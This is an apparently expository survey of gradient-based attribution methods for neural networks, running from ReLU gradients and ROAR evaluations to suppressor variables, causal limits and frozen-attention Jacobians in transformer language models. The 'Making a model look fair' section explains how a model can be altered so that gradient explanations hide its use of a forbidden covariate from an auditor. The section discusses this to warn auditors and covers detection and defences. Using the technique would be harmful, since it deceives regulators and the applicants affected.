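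Ghorbani, Abid and Zou drew attention to the fragility of explanations in 2019, and Lee and colleagues cite their work as a motivation. For each of 1,024 photographs, Lee and colleagues also searched for the change of at most 8/256 per pixel that most altered the gradient of their large image classifier. They had to use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by trial and error, because the second derivatives that a more direct search would follow are zero inside every region. For the ordinary network, the median change in the gradient was 1,118, compared with 777 for random perturbations of the same maximum size. Only 42 of the 1,024 altered photographs received a different label, although the search did not require the label to stay the same.

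This is possible because the gradient at an input is perpendicular to the surface of all inputs with the same output. Moving along this surface keeps the prediction fixed, and the gradient turns only as much as the surface curves. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces, so the gradient turns only at the edges between them. The inputs for which the small network outputs 2.6 lie on two straight lines that meet at (1.025, 1.025), where the gradient turns by about 27°. With thousands of pixels, a small step in any of thousands of independent directions leaves the output unchanged, and many edges are within reach.

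Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, makes the explanation more stable. The slope of softplus changes by at most β/4 per unit of the weighted sum, so a small β limits how fast the gradient can change. The table compares several gradients at the two inputs.

| Method | At (1.1, 1) | At (1.02, 1.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the ReLU network | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Average gradient, noise s = 0.1 | (1.24, 2.76) | (1.53, 2.47) |
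| Average gradient, noise s = 1 | (1.04, 2.09) | (1.05, 2.04) |
| Softplus gradient, β = 10 | (1.27, 2.73) | (1.52, 2.47) |
| Softplus gradient, β = 1 | (0.98, 2.03) | (0.98, 1.98) |

The most stable rows are also the furthest from the network's coefficients. At both inputs, their coefficient for x₂ is about twice the one for x₁, a ratio that doesn't occur in any of the network's four regions.

Both ReLU gradients in the first row are correct, because the network responds differently at the two inputs, so an attack of this kind doesn't make the gradient false. But if two applicants differ by less than the measurement error and a bank gives them different reasons for refusing a loan, neither has learned much about how to obtain one. Before using the coefficients to advise applicants, the bank should recompute them at several inputs within the measurement error and check whether their signs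 and ranking stay the same.

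## Does a large coefficient mean that the covariate matters?

Even if a coefficient keeps its sign and rank when the inputs vary within measurement error, it shows only how fast the network's output changes with one covariate. People usually want more from an explanation, so they take a large coefficient to mean that the network relied on the covariate for this prediction, that the covariate carries information about the outcome, or that changing the covariate would change the outcome. Each of these readings can be wrong even when the coefficients are exactly right.

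Whether a network relied on a covariate is a question about the model, so experiments on the model can help answer it. Researchers have run most of these experiments on images.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deleting the pixels with the largest gradients and measuring the drop in accuracy may not show whether those pixels matter, because a network that has only seen whole photographs may fail on a photograph with holes, wherever the holes are. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a 50-layer classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs and not from lost information.

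In their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), they used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked share, trained five new networks from scratch and averaged the networks' accuracy. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. They also ran the reverse test, in which only the highest-ranked pixels remain. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet when 10% of the pixels are left.

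| Ranking | Only the 10% ranked highest remain | Only the 10% ranked lowest remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| Squared gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 63.25% | 11.09% |

The last column shows the ROAR result. Removing the 90% of pixels with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing a random 90%, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than a random ranking.

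The middle column complicates this conclusion, because the 10% of pixels with the highest gradients were also more useful than a random 10%. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed gradient, so the lowest-ranked pixels have strongly negative gradients, not gradients near zero. The network is therefore highly sensitive to pixels at both ends of the ranking. When they squared the gradients first, which gives the same ranking as absolute values, the gradient did slightly better than random in ROAR as well. A saliency map uses absolute values, so it narrowly passes this test.

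Squaring the gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image and averaging them did far better. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they noticed that this method removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A retrained network can often predict a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, so ROAR may favour maps that mark connected areas. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this. On small photographs, smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its ROAR result to the level of methods whose maps were already smooth.

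ROAR also measures how much information the pixels provide to a new network, which can differ from how much the original network used them. If two pixels always have the same value, removing one of them takes no information away from a retrained network, even if the original network used only that one.

### Large gradients where there is no evidence

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked pixels by absolute gradient. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of networks retrained on the top k% of pixels minus the accuracy of networks retrained on the bottom k%. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a useful one scores above zero.

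Networks with two hidden layers had positive scores on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they did no better than a random ranking at most values of k. Deep residual networks had negative scores on two collections of photographs whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more useful ones. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples fairly consistently had positive scores. The sign of the gradient can't explain the negative scores, so they are stronger evidence against saliency maps than the original ROAR result. They aren't conclusive, though, because the set of removed pixels differs from image to image, and its outline may reveal the object to the retrained network.

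Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image in BlockMNIST has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients were large in both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients were large only there. Shah and colleagues call this "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images.

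It has been proved, in a simplified version of the problem, that a covariate can have a large coefficient even when another covariate determines the input's class. In the simplest case, an input has ten covariates. One of the first five is 1 or −1, all the others are 0, and the class is the sign of the nonzero one. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large for each of the first five covariates and zero for the last five. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units had the same kind of gradient.

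The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ also classifies every such input correctly. Suppose x₃ = 1 and the rest are 0. The coefficient of x₄ is correctly 1, because raising x₄ would raise the output as much as raising x₃, but x₄ contributes nothing to this prediction. Gradient times input gives 1 to x₃ and 0 to the other nine covariates. Feature leakage in this example is again the difference between sensitivity and contribution, and the error is to read a saliency map as showing the evidence for the prediction. Multiplying by the input removes less of the leakage in BlockMNIST itself, because the lines in the uninformative block have nonzero pixel values.

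A network can also avoid the problem by ignoring small values. The function

f = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)],

summed over the first five covariates, classifies every input correctly too. Its slope is zero for any covariate between −0.35 and 0.35, so at each input the gradient is nonzero only for the covariate that holds the evidence. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every covariate, and its gradients stood out at that covariate in the same way.

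### Randomising the weights

A weaker requirement is that an explanation should depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

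The gradient changed substantially in both checks. This was almost inevitable in a ReLU network, because the weights are factors in the product that gives the local coefficients. Guided backpropagation produced the same maps no matter how many layers were random, as expected from the experiment by Sixt and colleagues described earlier. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

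The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the ranking of the absolute attributions stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The small network shows how this can happen. Replacing its output weights (2, −1) with (−1, 2) changes the output at (2, 1) from 3.5 to 0.5 and the coefficients from (1, 3) to (1, −3). The saliency map is (1, 3) in both cases. Gradient times input changes from (2, 3) to (2, −3), but the two look identical in a picture that shows only absolute values. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that a handwritten 3 also remained visible in gradient times input after randomisation, and that a modified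 version of the method removed it.

Later work has made these checks look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the comparison between trained and random networks. On tasks designed to avoid this confound, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient in a modified version of the check. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies the check to time series, accepts that the check depends on the data and can't be the only basis for comparing methods. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) finds that two maps can look alike even when the backward calculations behind them differ, and proposes comparing the calculations instead.

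The checks can expose a method that ignores the model, but they can't show that the gradient's largest entries belong to the covariates that matter most. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, and gave the random numbers as its explanation, would also pass.

### Clinical comparisons in 2026

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large public database. They trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. They scored each method by how much more the predicted probability fell when they removed the covariates it ranked as relevant than when they removed those it ranked as irrelevant.

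Integrated gradients and SHAP beat a random ranking in all nine combinations of network and task, while DeepLIFT and LIME each beat it in only six. Fan and colleagues did not test the plain gradient. The closest method they tested was GIM, which was designed for attention layers but almost reduces to gradient times input in a network without attention. GIM beat the random ranking in seven of the nine combinations and ranked first on only one network, which had no attention.

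These results are more encouraging than ROAR's, but the experiment involved no retraining. In Hooker and colleagues' study, the gradient also seemed to work well until they retrained.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied five explanation methods, including plain saliency maps, to eleven image classifiers and three datasets, two of them chest X-rays. They measured how well the highlighted pixels matched areas that experts had marked. In most comparisons, larger networks did not score higher, and some accurate networks scored close to zero.

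A low score can mean that the map missed what the network used, or that the network used something outside the marked area, such as a chest drain from earlier treatment. The test measures whether the map agrees with the expert, so a faithful map should fail it if the network relies on the wrong evidence. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, the marked area covers 1.4% of the image on average, so a random ranking would put only about 1.4% of its top pixels inside.

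### What a theorem rules out

Consider two models with a single covariate:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔).

Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a zero baseline every complete method must attribute 1 to x in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. Someone who sees only the attribution and thinks both models equally likely can predict no better than chance whether a slightly larger x would raise the output.

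Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as the class of neural networks easily is, such a method can fail to improve on random guessing at questions about the model's behaviour. These include how the model behaves near the input, whether it depends on a spurious covariate, and what change would give a person a better decision.

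The theorem does not apply to incomplete attribution methods, such as the plain gradient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore summarise it too broadly as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. For the two models above, the gradients are 1 and −1, so a slight increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. In a ReLU network, the gradient gives the exact change in output until the input reaches the nearest boundary of its linear region.

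The theorem also requires a rich enough class of models, and networks without biases don't meet this condition. In these networks, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal gradient times input, as explained earlier, so dividing each attribution by the covariate's value gives the local coefficient, unless the value is zero. The theorem's conclusion about local behaviour therefore doesn't hold for this class, even though the method is complete and linear.

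The gradient can still fail to answer other questions. For g, we cannot tell from the gradient of −1 that the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x became 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. They find that this can outperform many complex attribution methods. One forward pass is enough to find the output at x = 0.

### A useful covariate that is unrelated to the outcome

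Even when a network clearly uses a covariate, the covariate need not be related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues warned neuroimaging researchers of this in 2014, using linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very small example. Suppose we want to predict s from

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where d is a disturbance unrelated to s. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best coefficients are (1, −1). They are equally large, although x₂ contains no information about s.

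A covariate like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a clinical case in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure changes with age. A model that predicts the disease from both may need to subtract the part of blood pressure that is due to age. If blood pressure rises with age, the coefficient for age is then negative. A doctor could conclude that older patients are at lower risk, when the risk is the same at every age. The coefficient means only that a given blood pressure indicates a lower risk in an older patient.

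Whether x₂ "matters" depends on whether it is used with x₁ or alone. Suppose s and d each have a variance of 1. Without x₂, the best linear prediction of s is x₁/2, which explains half of the variance instead of all of it. Removing x₂ and retraining would therefore make the prediction much worse, even though x₂ alone explains none of the variance in s.

Methods that multiply gradients by the input have the same problem. Suppose two patients both have s = 2, but one has d = 1 and the other has d = 5. Their covariates are (3, 1) and (7, 5), and the model predicts 2 for both. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give attributions of 3 and −1 for the first patient and 7 and −5 for the second. The attributions grow in magnitude with the disturbance d, even though d has no effect on the prediction.

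*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The examples do refute the belief that a coefficient shows how a covariate relates to the outcome, but (1, −1) is still a correct and easy-to-read description of the model.

The covariance between each covariate and the prediction shows which covariate carries the signal. It is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. This works for a linear model, which applies the same coefficients to every record. In a ReLU network, the coefficients apply only within one region, and most regions in the credit model described earlier contained a single record, which isn't enough to estimate a covariance.

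The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to check ROAR also contain suppressors. Only 4 of the 16 covariates are related to the outcome, but all 16 share a disturbance, so the best linear model gives weight to the other twelve in order to subtract it. When Hooker and colleagues removed those twelve without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which they count as a misleading result. With retraining, accuracy held until they began to remove the four informative covariates, because those four are enough to cancel the disturbance. Both results are correct, but the first is about the original model, which did use the twelve, and the second is about the data.

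### Directions in which there are no data

In the suppressor example, the data determine both coefficients. When two covariates always have the same value, they don't. Suppose a lender's records contain the same quantity twice, so that x₁ = x₂ for every applicant, and suppose the local model x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 applies to all of them. Adding c(x₁ − x₂) gives

(1 + c)x₁ + (3 − c)x₂ − 1.5.

The added term is zero for every applicant, so it changes no prediction and no measure of accuracy on such data. But the coefficients become (4, 0) if c = 3, (0, 4) if c = −1 and (11, −7) if c = 10. The data determine only the sum of the coefficients, 4, which is the slope when both covariates rise together.

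In a linear model trained by ordinary gradient descent, the individual coefficients then depend on the random starting point as well as the data. Both covariates have the same value in every record, so each training step changes both coefficients by the same amount. The difference between them never changes, so the coefficient that starts larger also ends larger. Training that starts at (0.3, −0.5) ends at (2.4, 1.6), while training that starts at (−0.5, 0.3) ends at (1.6, 2.4).

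Exact duplicates are rare, but strong correlation causes a milder form of the problem. In a regression with two covariates whose correlation is ρ, the sampling variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. For ρ = 0.99, this factor is about 50. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when covariates are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that some equally good models rank the covariates differently. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next. A lender who retrains a model every year could therefore give applicants different reasons for the same decisions.

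### Making a model look fair

The freedom to choose c is also an opportunity for deception. Suppose the lender may not use x₂, but x₁ is a permitted covariate that has the same value for every applicant. With c = 3, the coefficient of x₂ is zero, and an auditor who reads the gradient will find no sign of it. Every applicant still gets the same decision as before. In a ReLU network, one extra hidden unit is enough, because

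c·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 10) − 10c

equals c(x₁ − x₂) wherever x₁ − x₂ is greater than −10.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that people can easily manipulate explanations by using directions in which the data do not vary. It concludes that common explanation methods do not prove that a decision process is fair. This manipulation changes the model, unlike the small input changes discussed in the previous section, so it can affect the explanation of every prediction.

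The altered model's gradient correctly shows that changing x₂ alone would leave the output unchanged. But no two applicants differ in x₂ alone, so this is irrelevant to how the lender treats real people.

The same paper proposes keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along the data. When x₁ = x₂ for everyone, the gradient is projected onto the direction (1, 1), which replaces both coefficients with their average. The gradients (1, 3), (4, 0) and (11, −7) all become (2, 2), so the manipulation no longer changes the explanation. However, the projected gradient doesn't show how the output responds to one covariate alone. For large images, the directions along which the data lie are also difficult to estimate, and estimating them takes a lot of computation.

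A dishonest lender could instead leave the model alone and present a simpler, fairer-looking model as its explanation. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced this risk and demonstrated it with short lists of rules. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such substitutes also fit decisions about people whose data were not used to build them, and that they transfer to other models, so detection is likely to be difficult. An auditor with access to the network's weights can detect this second kind of deception by comparing the true gradient with the substitute's coefficients, because the two will differ.

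### Effects on the output and effects in the world

The gradient has a causal meaning within the network. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network as a causal system and ask how its output changes when one input is set to a new value. If the inputs don't cause one another, the effect of a very small change in one input, divided by the size of the change, is the partial derivative. This causal claim about the program's output needs no further evidence, because anyone can change an input and observe the result.

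Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't recommend the gradient as an attribution, partly because it depends on the values of the other inputs. They make the same objection to integrated gradients, using f = ab with the baseline (2, 2). When a = 3, the attribution to a is 3.5 if b = 5 but 51 if b = 100. Their own method averages the output over the other inputs, so a = 3 gets the same attribution in both cases. This is a reasonable summary of the whole model, but for a single prediction the dependence on b is correct, because adding one unit to a adds b to the output.

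Covariates do affect one another in the world. At (2, 1), raising only x₁ by 0.2 in the record raises the small network's output by 0.2. But if every real increase of 0.2 in x₁ also raises x₂ by 0.1, the output rises by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is 2.5 per unit of x₁ instead of 1.

Even this is only the effect on the prediction. The effect on the outcome can have the opposite sign. Suppose that the severity u of an illness raises a patient's risk by 1 per unit, that a drug lowers it by 0.4 per unit of dose, and that doctors give each patient the dose x = u. The risk is then

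u − 0.4x = 0.6x.

If the records contain the dose but not the severity, a model that predicts the risk as 0.6x is perfectly accurate. Its coefficient for the dose is +0.6, although more of the drug would help every patient. This happens in both linear regressions and neural networks, because the problem is in the data.

A coefficient equals the full effect of a covariate on the outcome only if the records contain every common cause of the two. None of the other covariates may be a consequence of that covariate, because holding them fixed would hide part of its effect. The way people entered the dataset must not have created a spurious relationship. The model's slope must also be right, which good predictions don't guarantee, as the example with x₁ = x₂ shows. Sarpong and Commey write that researchers who use attributions rarely state such assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even more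 rarely. For similar reasons, Wright and colleagues tell epidemiologists that methods designed for prediction do not by themselves identify risk factors.

### What a clinician or lender can say

For the 63-year-old from the earlier sections, the logit is 3.5. The local coefficients are 2 per unit of the blood value and ⅓ per year of age, and the age coefficient applies between ages 45 and 72. The table lists some statements that a clinician might want to base on these numbers.

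| Statement | Do the coefficients support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| With an age of 66 in the record, the logit would be 4.5 | Yes | Nothing, since 66 is inside the range |
| Age contributed more to this prediction than the blood value | Only against a stated baseline | The baseline and the method |
| Older people are more likely to have the disease | No | Data on age and the disease |
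| Treatment that lowers the blood value will lower this patient's risk | No | A trial, or the causal assumptions above |
| The model would be just as accurate without a covariate whose coefficient is near zero here | No | Retraining without it |

A report needs to state its attribution method because different methods can explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, based on choices such as the baseline and the path from it to the input. A report based on the plain gradient involves fewer of these choices, but it should still name the output, the units and the range over which the coefficients hold. Precise numbers can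 also make people trust a model more than they should. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite a warning by Ghassemi and colleagues that unfaithful explanations of clinical models may give users and regulators false confidence.

A lender faces the same limits when explaining a refusal. It can say that the score would have been higher with a larger income on the form, and by how much. It can't conclude from a zero coefficient for sex that the model treats men and women alike, because other covariates may act as proxies for sex. To check that, the lender has to compare the actual decisions for men and women.

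Refused applicants usually want to know what they could change. The lender can rerun the model with a higher income and report whether the decision changes. If another covariate depends on income, such as the ratio of debt to income, the lender has to change that too, or it will be testing an applicant who couldn't exist. The result shows the applicant how to get the loan from this model, but the coefficients don't show whether a higher income would also make the applicant more likely to repay.

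## Does the equivalence carry over to transformers?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block of hidden units then processes each token separately. The covariates are the coordinates of the embeddings. Readers can't interpret a single coordinate, so explanations usually give each token one score, the sum of its coordinates multiplied by their coefficients.

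The gradient of a transformer is easy to compute, but it gives only a tangent approximation, which starts to lose accuracy as soon as the input changes. In a piecewise-linear network, the gradient consists of the coefficients of a linear function that the network applies throughout a region.

### Multiplying and dividing by the input

Inside a region, a ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed numbers. A transformer also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The simplest case is

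y = a·b.

At a = 3 and b = 4, the output ab is 12, and the partial derivatives with respect to a and b are 4 and 3. Gradient times input gives 3·4 = 12 for a and 4·3 = 12 for b. These attributions sum to 2ab = 24, twice the output. The slope for a is b, so the slopes are not constant in any region around (3, 4).

The factor of 2 comes from how the output scales. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs by k multiplies the output by kᵈ. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 then gives

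Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = d · f(x).

A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree d = 1, so gradient times input sums to its output. A product of two inputs has d = 2, so the sum is twice the output.

Attention contains such products. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of values from the tokens it can draw on,

y = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σₖ exp(qₖ).

The score qᵢ measures how well token i matches the query, a vector computed from the token whose output the head is computing. (The formula omits the learned matrix that an actual head applies to the values.) The weights pᵢ and the values xᵢ both depend on the embeddings.

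Normalisation has the opposite effect. It divides a token's vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged and d = 0. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The derivatives of the first entry are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero instead of 0.6. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives how much attribution is lost in LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean. The attributions before the step sum to ε/(ε + Var) times the sum of those after it, where Var is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the total remains.

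The feed-forward blocks are the third obstacle. Many use GELU units, which have the mismatch between gradient and coefficients described earlier, or the similar SiLU, which multiplies a weighted sum by the sigmoid of that sum. The Llama 3 models use SwiGLU, which multiplies the output of a SiLU unit by a second weighted sum.

### Freezing the multipliers

The usual repair is to run the model on the input, record the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the gates, and treat these numbers as constants when computing the gradient. In the library PyTorch, a programmer does this by calling a function named detach on them. What remains is a chain of matrix products, as in a ReLU network with fixed masks. Its gradient gives exact coefficients c for every token, and

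logit = Σᵢ cᵢ · eᵢ + intercept,

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i. The intercept is zero if the model has no biases.

Unlike the masks of a ReLU network, attention weights and normalisation scales change with almost every change in the input. The coefficients are therefore the derivative of the frozen model, which can be quite different from the derivative of the actual model. In the earlier notation for self-explaining networks, freezing keeps θ(x) and drops the part of the derivative that comes from changes in θ.

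An attention head with two tokens shows the difference. The tokens have the values 2 and 1, the query is 1, and each score is the token's value times the query. The attention weights are then 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 1.731.

| Input | Value | Derivative of the actual head | Coefficient with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 0.928 | 0.731 |
| Second token | 1 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
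| Query | 1 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Sum of coefficient times value | | 2.124 | 1.731 |

Unlike the derivatives, the frozen coefficients reproduce the output, but they can mispredict how it changes. If the second token's value rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.009, while the token's frozen coefficient would give a rise of 0.027. A token's frozen coefficient and derivative can even have opposite signs. If the first token has the value 3 instead of 2, the second token's frozen coefficient is 0.119 but its derivative is −0.091, because raising the second token's value shifts attention away from the first token, whose value is larger.

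### Frozen attention and normalisation in classifiers

Ali and colleagues froze the attention weights and the normalisation scale, then applied gradient times input. They present this as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose epsilon rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network.

Ali and colleagues compared each model's output with the sum of its attributions on film reviews and handwritten digits. With freezing, the sums followed the outputs much more closely, although small differences remained. Without it, the sums for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. Ali and colleagues suspect that biases cause the remaining differences. They did not freeze the feed-forward blocks, so smooth activation functions could be another cause. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also notes that early versions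 of LRP for transformers used its rules only in the attention blocks.

They then tested the ranking of the inputs. For text, they started from a sequence of placeholder tokens, put the original tokens back in order of attribution, and recorded the probability of the correct class as they did so. For the digits, they added patches of the image to an empty graph. The table gives the area under the resulting curve (higher is better) for four of the nine datasets.

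| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.324 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Freezing both attention and normalisation worked best on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from freezing normalisation. Freezing attention alone helped little and made the result slightly worse on the long reviews. On the digits, ordinary gradient times input ranked the patches almost as well as the frozen version, even though its totals were nearly anticorrelated with the outputs, so attributions with the wrong sums can still give a good ranking.

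Later methods, such as AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024), adjust more of the backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar formulation, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass. The modified gradient comes from changing the backward rules at the nonlinearities, attention layers and normalisation layers. The paper uses the average size of these attributions as a stand-in for the average squared derivative. That substitution needs checking for each model, because a modified gradient can rank the inputs differently from the derivative. In the small attention head, the query has a larger derivative than the second token, but freezing the attention weights gives the query a coefficient of zero.

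### A language model as one matrix per token

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) applied freezing to whole language models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He froze the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function. For each input token, he then computed the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector from which the model predicts the next token, with respect to the input token's embedding. Many of these models have no biases, so multiplying each input token's Jacobian by its embedding and adding up the results should give exactly this vector.

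The reconstruction matched the output, apart from rounding error. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the error was about a millionth of the spread of the output values in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. As with OpenBox, the match confirms only that the code is correct.

Exactness at a single input is a weak requirement, because for any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y, however the network computes y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and attention pattern. But they are exact only at the input itself, and Golden writes that they will be extremely different a short distance away. The title's "locally linear" is therefore a much weaker claim than it would be for a ReLU network.

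Golden replies that the neighbourhood matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. Words can't be changed by small amounts, but a reader may still want to know what would happen with a different word. Swapping words is a large jump, like changing a binary covariate from 0 to 1, and the frozen matrix may not predict its effect correctly.

The matrices are also too large to read. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, an embedding has 3,072 coordinates, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Golden therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that a matrix amplifies most, and looked up the tokens closest to those directions. For the bridge prompt, these tokens included "bridge", "Marin" and likely next words such as "most", as well as others with no clear relation to the prompt.

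In a more demanding test, Golden computed a matrix from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into that layer while the model processed another prompt. Given "Here is a painting of the", one model then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the matrix evidently carries some content that transfers to other prompts. Golden describes these results as a pilot, with one example from each of three models. They don't test whether the coefficients assign the right importance to each token.

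### The half rule

When both factors in a product depend on the input, as in SwiGLU, we can choose what to freeze. Golden freezes the entire SiLU factor and lets the other vary. If the frozen factor is a = 3 and the other is b = 4, the attribution assigns all 12 to b and none to a. Freezing b instead would reverse this, and both versions reproduce the output exactly.

The half rule divides the credit equally. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, implement it by writing the product as

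y = ½ab + ½[ab],

where the bracket marks a constant. The output is unchanged, but the derivatives are halved to b/2 = 2 and a/2 = 1.5. Multiplying by the inputs gives 6 to each factor, and the total is 12.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that this restores the correct sum in a gated feed-forward block. With the sigmoid part of SiLU frozen at the values s, the hidden units compute

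h(x) = s ⊙ (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Doubling x quadruples h, so gradient times input sums to 2h(x), and halving the gradient corrects it. Without the correction, the attribution along a path would double at every gated block. After ten of them it would be 1,024 times too large, and long paths would swamp short ones.

Equal shares have some support from integrated gradients with a zero baseline and from the Shapley value, which both give ab/2 to each factor. For integrated gradients, this is because the derivative with respect to a rises evenly from 0 to b along the line from the baseline to the input, so it averages b/2. But the halved coefficients are not the slopes of the actual product, since raising a by 1 raises y by 4, not 2.

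### Predicting what happens when a component changes

RelP, short for relevance patching, applies these rules to components inside a language model. Researchers often test such a component by activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt, replacing the component's values with those from a second prompt, and measuring how much the output changes. Doing this for every component is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the component's values by the gradient. RelP replaces that gradient with coefficients computed with the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation multipliers frozen and the half rule applied to gates. Both estimates need two forward passes and one backward pass.

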